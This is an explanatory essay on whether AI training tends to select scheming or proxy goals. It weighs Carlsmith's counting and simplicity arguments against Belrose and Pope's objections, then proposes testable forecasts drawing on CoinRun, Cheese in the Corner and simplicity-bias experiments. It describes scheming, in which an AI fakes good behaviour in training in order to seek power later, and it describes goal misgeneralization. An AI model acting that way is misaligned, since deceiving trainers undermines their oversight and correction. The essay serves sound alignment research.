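# Using quantitative learning theory to test arguments about which goals AI training selects

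## The arguments about which goals training selects

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model can have a trillion of them. Training starts from random weights. Engineers choose a loss, which measures how badly the network does on the training data, and an algorithm, usually stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss on small batches of examples. In reinforcement learning, the network takes actions and receives a score, the reward, and the updates make well-rewarded actions more likely. Nobody writes a goal into the network. If the trained system steers towards some outcome, that learned goal is a by-product of whichever weights SGD found.

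The training data do not determine which goal training selects. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger illustrates this in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) with a network trained to separate two classes of picture. Everything in the first class is blue and has one shape, and everything in the second is red and has another. A rule about colour and a rule about shape both fit the data perfectly, but they disagree when the colours are swapped. Hubinger reports that networks consistently go by colour. Inductive bias is whatever makes training produce one solution rather than another when both fit the data.

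Goals raise the same problem. Suppose the designers reward a system for collecting gold coins, and every round gold object in training is a coin. A system whose goal is to collect round gold objects then gets the same reward as one with the intended goal of collecting coins. The two systems behave differently only out of distribution, in situations unlike those in training. If the system with the proxy goal of collecting round gold objects still pursues it competently there, this is called goal misgeneralization, which researchers have observed in simple game-playing agents.

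A more worrying possibility is scheming, in which a system behaves well in training or testing in order to gain power, or to pursue some other goal, later. According to Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), such a system must understand the process that is training it, care about something beyond the episode (roughly the stretch of time that training rewards it for), and conclude that high reward now is a good route to power later. Hubinger borrows the researcher Ajeya Cotra's comparison to a child who has inherited a company and must choose someone to run it. A candidate who plans to exploit the position will interview just as well as an honest one. Scores for behaviour in training likewise cannot separate a scheming system from an honest one, so Hubinger concludes that the outcome depends on inductive bias.

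### The counting argument

Carlsmith's counting argument compares schemers with other systems that would also earn high reward. Some of these other systems want what the designers specified, some pursue a proxy without thinking about training, and some want reward within the episode for its own sake.

1. A system that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. If the reward is for gold coins, it must want coins, or something that accompanies coins almost perfectly, or the reward.
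2. A schemer can want nearly anything, so long as the goal is long-term. Paperclips, staples and happiness all supply the same reason to perform well now, provided that scheming really is a good strategy.
3. Among systems with high reward, there are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

The counting argument is better than the general worry that good goals are a small target, because it accounts for selection. Engineers can build a car even though most arrangements of its parts are not a car, because they do not pick arrangements at random. The premise of the counting argument is that training will likewise find a system with high reward, and the claim is that schemers outnumber other systems within that group.

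Carlsmith calls the direct move from step 3 to step 4 the strict counting argument, and does not accept it. The move works if SGD is equally likely to produce any individual high-reward model. It could also work if we treat the models as equally likely because we do not know which ones SGD favours. But SGD may favour one class of models over another. In Carlsmith's analogy, Bob is going out to eat in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters.

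Training can also overcome a large count in relatively few steps. Suppose schemer-like goals outnumber the others by 2<sup>100</sup> to 1, and each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of goals still in play. A hundred steps would then cancel the advantage, and a large training run may have more than a million. Carlsmith invented the ratio for illustration, and nobody has shown that a training step does halve the set of goals, but the example shows that a large count alone is weak evidence that training will select schemer-like goals.

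Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version, the hazy counting argument. On this argument, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight without some further account of why training would avoid them. The number of goals that lead to scheming still matters. Carlsmith would not give much weight, for example, to the possibility that a model plays along in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, since only one peculiar goal leads to it. Carlsmith concedes that the argument is unprincipled and informal, but it contributes a good deal to the report's estimate of about 25% that a goal-directed model somewhat above human level, aware of its situation and trained by standard methods on varied long tasks, would perform well substantially as a way of seeking power.

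### The simplicity argument

A second argument often travels with the first. It needs a premise about what SGD prefers.

1. Among solutions that fit the training data, SGD favours simpler ones.
2. The candidate systems know much the same things and plan in much the same way, so they differ in complexity mainly through their goals.
3. Any long-term goal can motivate scheming, which leaves SGD free to use the simplest one available. A non-schemer's goal has to match what training rewards, and that may be complicated.
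4. So the simplest schemer is simpler than the simplest non-schemer, and SGD favours it.

Calling a network's algorithm "simple" might mean that someone could rewrite it as a short program, or that it occupies few of the network's weights. Carlsmith mostly means the second, because a network that uses fewer weights for one job has more left for earning reward. "Simpler" can also just mean "more probable beforehand", but then the first premise is true by definition and step 4 repeats the counting argument.

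Carlsmith thinks the advantage is probably real but tiny. If a trillion-weight model devotes at most 1% of its weights to concepts as complicated as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts, then each takes up about a million weights, or one millionth of the model. Even that overstates the saving, because a schemer has to understand what its trainers want in order to fake it, so it needs the concept anyway. A model that actually wants what its trainers want needs extra weights only to connect that concept to its motivations, and Carlsmith roughly estimates that this takes no more than about 50 weights.

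A schemer also has to use computation to work out that it should play along. If this takes ten of the 10,000 reasoning steps available for each input, it uses 0.1% of the model's serial computation, while scheming saves 0.0001% of its weights. These figures are guesses and measure different resources, but a defender of the simplicity argument would still have to explain why the saving in weights should outweigh the extra computation. The second premise also looks doubtful, because the extra reasoning may itself need extra weights.

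If SGD searches for the simplest long-term goal, a system trained entirely on gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, because hydrogen is easy to specify. Carlsmith finds this hard to believe. One could answer that training makes some concepts simpler to use as goals by making them prominent, but coins and reward are the most prominent concepts in such training, so this would make non-schemers' goals simpler too.

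### The overfitting objection

The best-known attack on both arguments is *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), by the machine learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. It parodies the arguments by applying their reasoning to overfitting, which is when a network does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. To do well on new examples, a network has to compute a fairly specific function, while an overfitting network can do almost anything outside the training set. By this reasoning, SGD should produce an overfitting network because there are "more" of them, but in practice it usually does not.

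Belrose and Pope discuss networks that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A function that gets the 992 problems right may return any of the 19,999 sums for each remaining pair. The proportion of such functions that get even half the unseen problems right is so small that standard high-precision software rounds it to zero, yet the trained networks generalized. Wider networks can represent more functions, most of which generalize badly. If counting functions predicted generalization, wider networks should do worse, but with suitable settings they usually do better.

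Networks can represent functions that fit the training data and fail on everything else. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do this. The resulting networks had near-perfect training accuracy but performed at about chance level on new data. Ordinary SGD found a solution that scored 98.5% on the same test, even though many of the bad solutions lay close to it in weight space.

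Belrose and Pope argue that both counting arguments go wrong by relying on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome equal probability when we have no reason to favour any. They point out that the rule works for dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often. Elsewhere, the probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. In the extreme case, dividing them into "it happens" and "it does not" gives any event a probability of one half.

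A more recent post, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), illustrates the point with Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. The probability is 1/3 if the chord's two endpoints are chosen at random on the circle, 1/2 if the chord is drawn at a right angle to a radius through a random point on it, and 1/4 if the chord's midpoint is chosen at random inside the circle. Each method treats something different as uniformly random, and the question doesn't specify which method to use.

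Some philosophers defend the principle of indifference by applying it only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining an outcome. This restricted version would still support the argument about scheming if an AI had something like a slot for its goal and the rest of its behaviour followed from what was in the slot. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such a slot, because a planner that could serve any goal needs a lot of machinery that it never uses for its actual task. They think the network learns many habits suited to particular contexts, and that "goal" is a label people put on the resulting behaviour.

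They answer the simplicity argument with another parody. A network could return a constant for every input outside the training set, and a constant is very simple, so by the same logic SGD should prefer overfitting. They also expect the real inductive biases to work against scheming, partly because networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly in response to a subtle cue. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at 0.1% or less. This is not strictly comparable with Carlsmith's 25%, which assumes a model that already has goals and understands its situation.

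### The replies

Carlsmith replied in the discussion below the essay, arguing first that someone who knew nothing about SGD would have been right to take overfitting seriously, and that a reasonable guess can turn out false. If a town has more cinemas than golf courses and Bob goes golfing, we learn little about where Bob eats. To apply the lesson of overfitting to scheming, one has to identify a property that generalizing networks share and schemers lack. Behaving the same way on training and test data is not such a property, because a schemer pursues a single goal throughout and may do very well on an ordinary test. The obvious candidate is simplicity, but the dispute is about whether simplicity favours schemers.

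This seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from the overfitting evidence. The addition networks refute the assumption that SGD samples evenly from the functions that fit the training data, but they do not bear directly on a choice between two systems that would both add correctly. Carlsmith also doubts the second parody, because a function that computes sums on the training problems and then switches to a constant needs some way to recognize those problems, and that is not simple.

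Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope had counted functions, meaning complete tables of inputs and outputs, even though one function can have many implementations. If programs must fill exactly 1,000 bits, one that memorizes the training answers might use 600 and leave 400 that can hold anything, while one that states the general rule might use 100 and leave 900. Each free bit doubles the number of programs, so those that contain the rule outnumber the memorizers by 2<sup>500</sup> to 1. Under this count, networks should generalize, so the parody no longer works. Counting and simplicity are therefore closely related (Steven Byrnes, another commenter, called them two sides of the same coin), since a short specification leaves more room for variation.

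Belrose and Pope used the findings about wide networks against counting arguments, but Hubinger takes them as evidence of a bias towards simplicity. In Hubinger's view, a bigger network should generalize better because it gives SGD a larger set of algorithms in which to search for a simple one.

The correction helps the argument about scheming less than it helps the argument about overfitting. One of the essay's authors replied that a rule favoring short programs is already a substantive assumption about what is likely, and that there is no reason to expect reasoning about abstract programs to apply to neural networks. Hubinger's own talk also did not carefully count programs or weights. It compared three people who follow the Bible: Christ, who shares God's values; Martin Luther, who sets out to obey the text; and Blaise Pascal, who obeys for fear of the consequences. In this comparison,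 there is essentially one Christ, several Luthers, and a huge number of Pascals, who can care about anything. If the count is over weights, there cannot literally be one Christ, because many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. Hubinger said in the discussion that a count over the actual weights would be welcome, but that nobody understood weight space well enough to do one.

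### The missing measure

It helps to split the odds of getting a schemer into two ratios:

$$\frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{non-schemer})}=\frac{\text{number of schemers}}{\text{number of non-schemers}}\times\frac{\text{average chance of one schemer}}{\text{average chance of one non-schemer}}$$

In the strict counting argument, the first ratio is a guess and the second is set to one. In the addition example, the first ratio, of bad functions to good ones, is too large to compute. SGD finds good functions anyway, so the second ratio must be small enough to outweigh the first. The same could be true of schemers. But Belrose and Pope have no measurement of the second ratio for goals either, and justifying a figure of 0.1% requires that measurement as much as justifying 25% does.

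Both sides lack a measure, which is a rule that gives each possible solution a weight. With a measure, one could add up the weights of the schemers and compare the total with that of the other solutions. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that "count" is a loose stand-in for this. Once the discussion turned to measures, the two sides were closer than the essay's title suggests. One of its authors agreed that a correct version of the calculation uses the distribution from which engineers draw a network's initial parameters, and objected only to calling it a counting argument, since it no longer appeals to indifference.

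Some defenders of counting arguments think the choice of measure hardly matters. A commenter on the 2026 post argued that friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any space one might choose. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments and offered a parallel from biology: only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs readily.

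Bertrand's puzzle has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord. In training, engineers do specify the procedure. They draw initial weights from a known distribution, feed in data in some order and run a known algorithm, so over many repetitions each kind of solution would appear with some definite frequency. Learning theory tries to predict these frequencies from the architecture and the data, so this part of the dispute is a technical question. Learning theory cannot settle the whole dispute, because whether scheming would be a good strategy for gaining power depends on the world outside the network. And if Belrose and Pope are right that a goal is only a description of behaviour, someone still has to decide which behaviours count as having a goal.

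## Stating the argument so that an experiment could refute it

If each kind of goal would appear with a definite frequency over many training runs, an argument about which goals training selects should imply something about those frequencies. Formal work often shows only that an outcome is possible. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, includes a lemma about two goals that both fit everything the agent encounters in training. If the goals diverge substantially elsewhere, then by this lemma training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in new situations. No experiment could refute this, because "may" also allows for an agent that pursues the right goal.

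To make the argument refutable, one has to list the rival goals, find situations where they require different actions, choose a measure that weights them, derive a number from it, and write down in advance which results would count against that number.

### Rival goals and distinguishing cases

An experimenter can observe what an agent does much more easily than what it wants, so the rival goals have to be stated as policies, which are rules that determine what the agent does in every situation it might meet. For example, "it wants the coin" becomes "it takes the shortest safe route to the coin", and "it wants to finish the level" becomes "it runs to the right". The rival policies must earn the same or nearly the same reward in training. Otherwise the difference in reward explains which one training selects, leaving little for inductive bias to explain.

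A distinguishing case is a test situation in which the rivals behave differently. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues built such cases for image classifiers in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021). In their training images, colour, shape and size always varied together, so any one of them was enough to find the right label. The test images broke this link. A small blue triangle, for instance, might have label 1's size, label 2's shape and label 3's colour, so the network's answer shows which cue it learned. They trained three quite different architectures from ten random starting points each, and all three relied far more on colour than on shape or size.

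They also trained networks on photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity varied together. The networks were perfectly accurate when the cues agreed, but none of the three cues was enough to explain this accuracy, so the networks had probably found a cue that the researchers had not listed. A list of rival goals can also be incomplete, so a forecast needs a category for agents that follow none of the listed goals.

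### One intended goal against 99 proxies

Suppose 100 policies fit the training data perfectly. One pursues the intended goal and the other 99 pursue proxies. If training is equally likely to produce each policy, it has a 1% chance of producing the one that pursues the intended goal.

Now suppose that training favours policies with a short description. The description length L is the number of bits needed to specify a policy, and each policy gets a weight of 2<sup>−L</sup>, so each extra bit halves its weight. If the intended goal takes 10 bits and each proxy takes 20, the odds in favour of the intended goal are

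$$\frac{2^{-10}}{99\times 2^{-20}}=\frac{1024}{99}\approx 10.3$$

which is a probability of about 91%. Swapping the lengths reduces it to about one in 100,000.

| Measure | Chance of the intended goal | Log odds, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1% | −6.6 |
| Intended goal 10 bits, each proxy 20 | 91% | +3.4 |
| Intended goal 20 bits, each proxy 10 | 0.001% | −16.6 |

The last column gives the logarithm of the odds to base 2. Log odds are convenient because the two parts of the argument become terms that one can add:

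$$\log_2\frac{P(\text{intended})}{P(\text{any proxy})}=(L_{\text{proxy}}-L_{\text{intended}})-\log_2 99$$

The intended goal outweighs the 99 proxies combined if its description is more than 6.6 bits shorter than theirs. With a million proxies, the required difference would be only about 20 bits.

These lengths are invented, and real ones depend on the language used to write the descriptions. But all three rows contain the same 100 policies, so saying that proxies outnumber the intended goal is not enough to make a prediction. Saying that training favours simplicity is not enough either, unless one also says which goal is simpler and by how much.

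### Forecasts that could fail

To test a forecast of log odds, one trains many networks that differ only in their random seed (the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights) and counts how many pursue the intended goal in the distinguishing cases. If the forecast is 91% and only 60 of 100 networks do so, the forecast is wrong. In this example, ten networks would be enough to rule out equal weighting, but not to tell 91% from 80%.

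A crossover, the point at which one goal overtakes another, is often easier to forecast. In the last row of the table, the intended goal starts 16.6 bits behind. If we add distinguishing cases to the training data, in which the intended policy always gives the right answer and every proxy gives it with probability one half, each case doubles the odds in favour of the intended goal, which takes the lead at the 17th case. Its chance is about 1% with 10 cases and above 99% with 25. An experimenter who found no change between 10 and 25 cases would refute the forecast without having to measure any frequency precisely.

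A scaling law describes how such a crossover moves when another quantity changes, such as the size of the training set. If 17 distinguishing cases are enough regardless of how much other data there is, they make up 1.7% of a training set of 1,000 examples but 0.17% of one of 10,000, so the required share should fall in inverse proportion to the size of the training set. An experiment would refute this law if the required share stayed at 1.7% in the larger set.

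Some theories are better suited to predicting the order in which an agent learns behaviors, for example that it will learn to go to a fixed place before it learns to look for an object there. The experimenter saves copies of the network during training and runs each one on the cases that distinguish the two behaviors. If the agents regularly learn to look for the object first, the theory has failed.

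### CoinRun

The best-known demonstrations of goal misgeneralization use CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts on the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin on the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels like these, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

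At least two proxies fit this behaviour, "move right" and "go to the end wall", so the researchers made the wall permeable to distinguish between them. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. A forecaster therefore has to specify whether a forecast about CoinRun concerns the agent's actions or the critic's estimates.

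When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, misgeneralization fell sharply. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere in the level.

Success rates in CoinRun are easy to misread because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. To account for accidental collisions, Langosco and colleagues also measured how often their agents would have hit an invisible coin.

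They expected agents to learn proxies that were easier to learn than the intended goal or that offered more frequent feedback. This is a reasonable explanation of "move right", but they did not quantify it, and the smallest nonzero share of randomized levels they tried was 2%. The CoinRun experiments showed that misgeneralization happens, but not where the crossover lies.

### Cheese in the Corner

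Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, went looking for the crossover. In their main environment, Cheese in the Corner, a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 maze and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. The proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. (Other researchers have since used a version of this environment to measure learning coefficients, which come from singular learning theory and describe how complex a solution is.)

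The paper calls a maze non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. This holds when the cheese is in the corner, since the shortest route to the corner is then also the shortest route to the cheese. A maze is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than an amount C short of the best possible reward for the intended goal. Mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing, because a mouse can go to the corner, stay there and get no reward. The exceptions are mazes in which walls cut off the cheese, because every policy then scores zero.

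The experimenters use a mixing parameter, α, to control the share of distinguishing mazes in training. The cheese is always in the corner when α = 0 and can be anywhere when α = 1. They trained agents with eight seeds at 0, at 1, and at values from one in 100,000 to one in ten. They then tested the trained agents on distinguishing mazes.

With ordinary training, which draws mazes at random from this mixture, the agents kept misgeneralizing until α reached about 10%. They did well when the cheese was in the corner, and they still reached the corner reliably when the cheese was elsewhere. Checking that they reached the corner matters because an agent that couldn't navigate the maze could also get a low score.

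The researchers compared ordinary training with methods based on regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent obtains. These methods estimate the agent's regret in each maze, store the mazes where it is highest, and train on them again. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so the store fills with distinguishing mazes. All the regret-based methods produced agents that generalized correctly at α = 1%, and some did so at lower values.

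#### What the theorems establish

Two theorems accompany these experiments. Both assume that training comes within a small amount ε of the best score on its objective.

The theorem on ordinary training concerns average reward, with the total reward from each maze scaled between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, there is a policy that counts as good enough in training but pursues the proxy optimally after deployment. The proof constructs a mouse that heads for the corner in every maze. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing mazes and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If a share β of the mazes in deployment is distinguishing, the mouse's average reward in deployment is more than βC below the best possible.

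The other theorem concerns minimax expected regret. Here an imaginary adversary responds to each policy by choosing the mixture of mazes in which that policy's expected regret is highest, and training looks for the policy whose worst case is least bad:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}\,G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

where G is the expected regret of policy π on a mixture of mazes Λ. Any policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best possible reward in deployment, whatever mazes it meets there. The proof is short. An agent that sees the whole maze could act optimally in every one, so the minimum is zero. A policy within ε of zero in the worst case has regret of at most ε in every other case, including deployment.

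This guarantee requires that training can reach the distinguishing mazes and that the reward is correct in them. It also weakens if the agent sees only part of its surroundings or if the adversary is imperfect, as it is in real regret-based methods. In a harder environment with keys and chests, one such method estimated the best achievable reward so poorly that it did worse than ordinary training.

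#### From a theorem to a forecast

The theorem on ordinary training fits the measured threshold of 10%, but it would have fitted 0.1% or 30% just as well. It shows that a bad policy can count as good enough, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they are not modelling inductive bias. They also did not measure ε separately, so one can always suppose it was large enough.

The same arithmetic also gives a prediction that an experiment could refute. A mouse that loses more than C in reward in every distinguishing maze loses more than αC on average, so it no longer counts as good enough once αC reaches ε. Suppose training reliably came within 0.05 of the best average reward in earlier runs, and ignoring the cheese lowers reward by at least 0.5 in each distinguishing maze. Misgeneralization of this kind should then disappear by α = 10%. If it persisted above that share while training still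 came within 0.05 of the best average reward, something in the calculation would be wrong.

Another of the paper's environments, Cheese on a Dish, shows the risk of forecasting a threshold from a count of goals. The proxy goal there is to reach a dish that usually holds the cheese, and ordinary training succeeded from about α = 1%. In the main experiments, the network received the dish's position in six input channels and the cheese's position in only one. When the researchers also gave the dish's position in only one channel, agents became fairly robust even at small values of α. The rival goals were the same in both versions, so the change must come from how easily the network could learn each of them.

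Longer training also moved the threshold. At α = 0.1%, agents in Cheese on a Dish gradually stopped misgeneralizing when ordinary training continued beyond 200 million steps, as one would expect if the number of distinguishing mazes matters more than their share. Extra training helped less at lower shares. But if the number of steps needed is inversely proportional to α, then α = 0.01% would need more than 2 billion steps, and the longest runs had 1.5 billion, so they were too short to show whether this relationship holds.

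### Standards for a good test

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, want a theory of training to make unambiguous quantitative statements, to support them with simple, repeatable measurements, and to be explicit about what it cannot describe. A theory can appear to meet these standards without predicting anything. In the example with 99 proxies, if 60 of 100 trained agents pursued the intended goal, a difference in description length of 7.2 bits would explain the result. If only 20 did, a difference of 4.6 bits would explain it just as well. A theory with one adjustable constant can match any single number, and a reader who sees only the finished graph may not realize that the theorist chose the constant to fit the result.

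A new experiment tests the theory only if the constant stays fixed. With 999 proxies of the same length and the difference still at 7.2 bits, the intended goal should win in about 13 runs out of 100. So the theorist should estimate constants from one set of experiments and use them to predict the results of another, preferably of a different kind. Brown and Young (2026) did this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They fitted a model of maze agents' preferences to agents trained in one stage and used it to predict the preferences of agents trained in two stages, although they trained each agent with only one seed.

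A forecast should also beat a simple baseline, such as equal probabilities for every outcome or a guess that the new result will match the last one. In the example, a forecast of 13% is impressive only if the result moves from 60% to somewhere near 13%. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, warn that researchers often tune their own method more than the baseline, which makes the method look better than it is.

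Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments shows most clearly why several seeds are needed. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so an obvious explanation is that these networks prefer colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line.

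Their explanation is that a digital image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and green ones. An agent that learned to find the yellow line through the green channel will also go for a green line, while one that used the red channel will go for the yellow gem. The channel an agent used varied with the seed. This explanation is incomplete, since an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choices between the gem and the red line. Even so, "networks prefer colour" fitted the original result but would have been a wrong prediction for the green line.

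Detecting rare outcomes takes even more runs. Among 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. An experiment with five or ten seeds would almost certainly have missed it.

Even with many seeds and separate data, researchers can still choose what to measure after seeing the results. Hofman and colleagues give the example of predicting how often people repost messages on social media. If the task is to predict whether a message will get at least ten reposts, a model can be almost 100% accurate, mainly because so few messages do. If the task is to predict the number of reposts, the same model and data explain only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result. In experiments on goals, researchers can similarly choose which mazes count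 as distinguishing and how to classify an agent that goes for the cheese half the time.

Hofman and colleagues therefore propose recording a plan in two stages. Before training any model, researchers write down the question, the data, the measure of success and the baselines. After choosing a final model, they record that choice too, and only then run the model on the test data. If the forecast fails and they adjust the theory, they need new test data, because they fitted the adjusted theory to the old data.

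## Measuring simplicity as description length

The example with 99 proxies used invented lengths of 10 and 20 bits. Measuring the lengths instead requires a definition of description length. The standard one is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object in a chosen programming language. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because one line of code prints them, while a typical record of two million coin tosses has no description much shorter than itself.

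No program can compute the complexity of every object. If one could, a program only a few thousand bits long could go through all strings in order, calculate the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But by definition, no program shorter than a million bits can print that string.

One can still find an upper limit on a file's complexity. If a compressor shrinks the file to 5,000 bits, 5,000 bits plus the length of the decompressor are enough to describe it. The true complexity may be much lower. For example, ordinary compressors detect no pattern in the digits of pi, although a short program generates them.

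The length of the shortest description also depends on the language. Any general-purpose language can run programs from another through an interpreter, so changing the language lengthens the shortest description by at most the length of that interpreter. This result is called the invariance theorem. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains why the choice of language still matters. For two fixed languages, the difference per symbol vanishes as sequences grow longer, but for one particular object, one can choose two languages whose shortest descriptions differ in length by any amount. An argument about goals compares a few particular objects, and if each extra bit halves a goal's weight, a 100-bit interpreter could reverse the result.

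### Evidence that networks favour simple functions

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured the bias toward simple functions in networks with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The inputs can take 128 combinations of values, so each function can be written as a list of 128 bits, and there are 2<sup>128</sup> possible functions. They set the weights at random 100 million times, recorded which function each setting computed, and estimated its complexity K with a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, the method behind zip files. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had already found that the most probable functions in such an experiment all have low complexity.

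The probability of a function with complexity K fell roughly as 2<sup>−K</sup>, while the number of such functions grows as 2<sup>K</sup>. The two effects cancel, so random networks were about equally likely to produce a function of any given complexity, even though complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. This is direct evidence against weighting all functions equally. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fit 64 of the inputs did no better than chance on the other 64.

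Mingard and colleagues then weakened the preference for simple functions by drawing the initial weights from a distribution eight times as wide. The simplest functions were still about 10<sup>25</sup> times more probable than the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that together they held most of the probability. After training, these networks made many more errors on new inputs when the target function was simple. A forecast therefore also has to specify how steeply a function's probability falls with each additional bit of description length.

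Sterkenburg disputes one reading of these results, that the networks approximate a universal preference for simplicity. Any set of probabilities corresponds to some code in which the probable things have short descriptions, so any bias is a bias towards simplicity in some language. Mingard and colleagues got similar results with other complexity measures, which weakens this objection, but only for these small functions. In the preprint of the same study, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues suggested that much of the recent progress in large models comes from biases well beyond simplicity. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) discusses evidence that the strength of the simplicity bias also depends on the network's activation function, the nonlinear operation that each unit applies to its input.

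### Memorizing and generalizing

The best worked example of a forecast based on description length concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to adapt to examples in its input without changing its weights. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) in three artificial settings. In each setting, they drew D tasks at random, with D between 4 and 4,096, and built all the training sequences from those tasks.

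| Setting | What the network must predict | Memorizing strategy | Generalizing strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and Urns | The next ball drawn from an urn with unknown proportions | Work out which of the D training urns the balls probably came from | Count the balls of each type so far and add one to each count |
| Linear regression | The output of an unknown linear rule, after noisy examples | Work out which of the D training rules fits the examples | Estimate the rule afresh from the examples by ridge regression, a standard statistical method |
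| Classification | The label of an item that resembles one shown earlier in the sequence | Recall the item's label from training and ignore the sequence | Copy the label of the most similar item in the sequence |

The memorizing strategy treats every sequence as coming from one of the D training tasks. This is true in training, so memorizing almost always has the lower training loss. The generalizing strategy does better on new tasks, so new tasks distinguish the two strategies. Memorizing also requires a table of all D tasks, so its description gets longer as D grows.

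The transformers trained on few tasks memorized almost from the start. Those trained on many tasks generalized and usually kept doing so for as long as training lasted. Those trained on an intermediate number generalized first and later switched to memorizing, even though the data had not changed.

### The formula and its crossover time

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the switch with Bayes' rule. The odds of memorizing (M) against generalizing (G) after training equal the odds before training times the ratio of the training data's probability under M to its probability under G. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum.

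The strategies' complexity determines their odds before training. A strategy of complexity K gets a prior weight of 2 to the power −K<sup>β</sup>, where the exponent β converts program length into a penalty suited to a transformer. M is usually the more complex strategy, so the prior adds a negative term to its log odds.

The other term comes from the data. A strategy's loss L is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the data, so each sequence that an ideal learner sees adds L<sub>G</sub> − L<sub>M</sub> to the log odds of memorizing. Real networks learn less from each further sequence. If the excess loss after n training steps is proportional to n<sup>−α</sup>, adding it up over N steps gives an amount of evidence proportional to N<sup>1−α</sup>. (This α has nothing to do with the share of distinguishing mazes in Cheese in the Corner.) With a constant γ for the speed of learning,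 the log odds are

$$\log\frac{P(M)}{P(G)}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\underbrace{(L_G-L_M)}_{\Delta L}-\underbrace{\ln 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\right)}_{\Delta K}$$

Early in training the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. The loss term grows with N, and the network switches when the two are equal:

$$N^{*}=\left(\frac{\Delta K}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

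If α is 0.5, the exponent in this formula is 2, so halving the loss gap quadruples the time to the crossover. Suppose a network switches after 10,000 steps. With a smaller gap and everything else unchanged, it would switch later:

| Loss gap, compared with the original | Crossover |
|---|---|
| The same | 10,000 steps |
| One half | 40,000 steps |
| One tenth | 1,000,000 steps |
| Zero | Never |

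With no gap, the first term stays at zero and the log odds stay at −ΔK, so further training never displaces the simpler strategy. This case matters most for goals, because an intended goal and a proxy that earn exactly the same reward in training have no gap.

A few distinguishing cases create a small gap, roughly proportional to their share of the data. If only the number of distinguishing mazes matters, cutting their share from 0.1% to 0.01% in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' Cheese on a Dish should raise the training needed from over 200 million steps to over 2 billion. The formula with α at 0.5 predicts over 20 billion. Wurgaft and colleagues did not study reinforcement learning, so this value of α is a guess, but longer runs could distinguish the two predictions.

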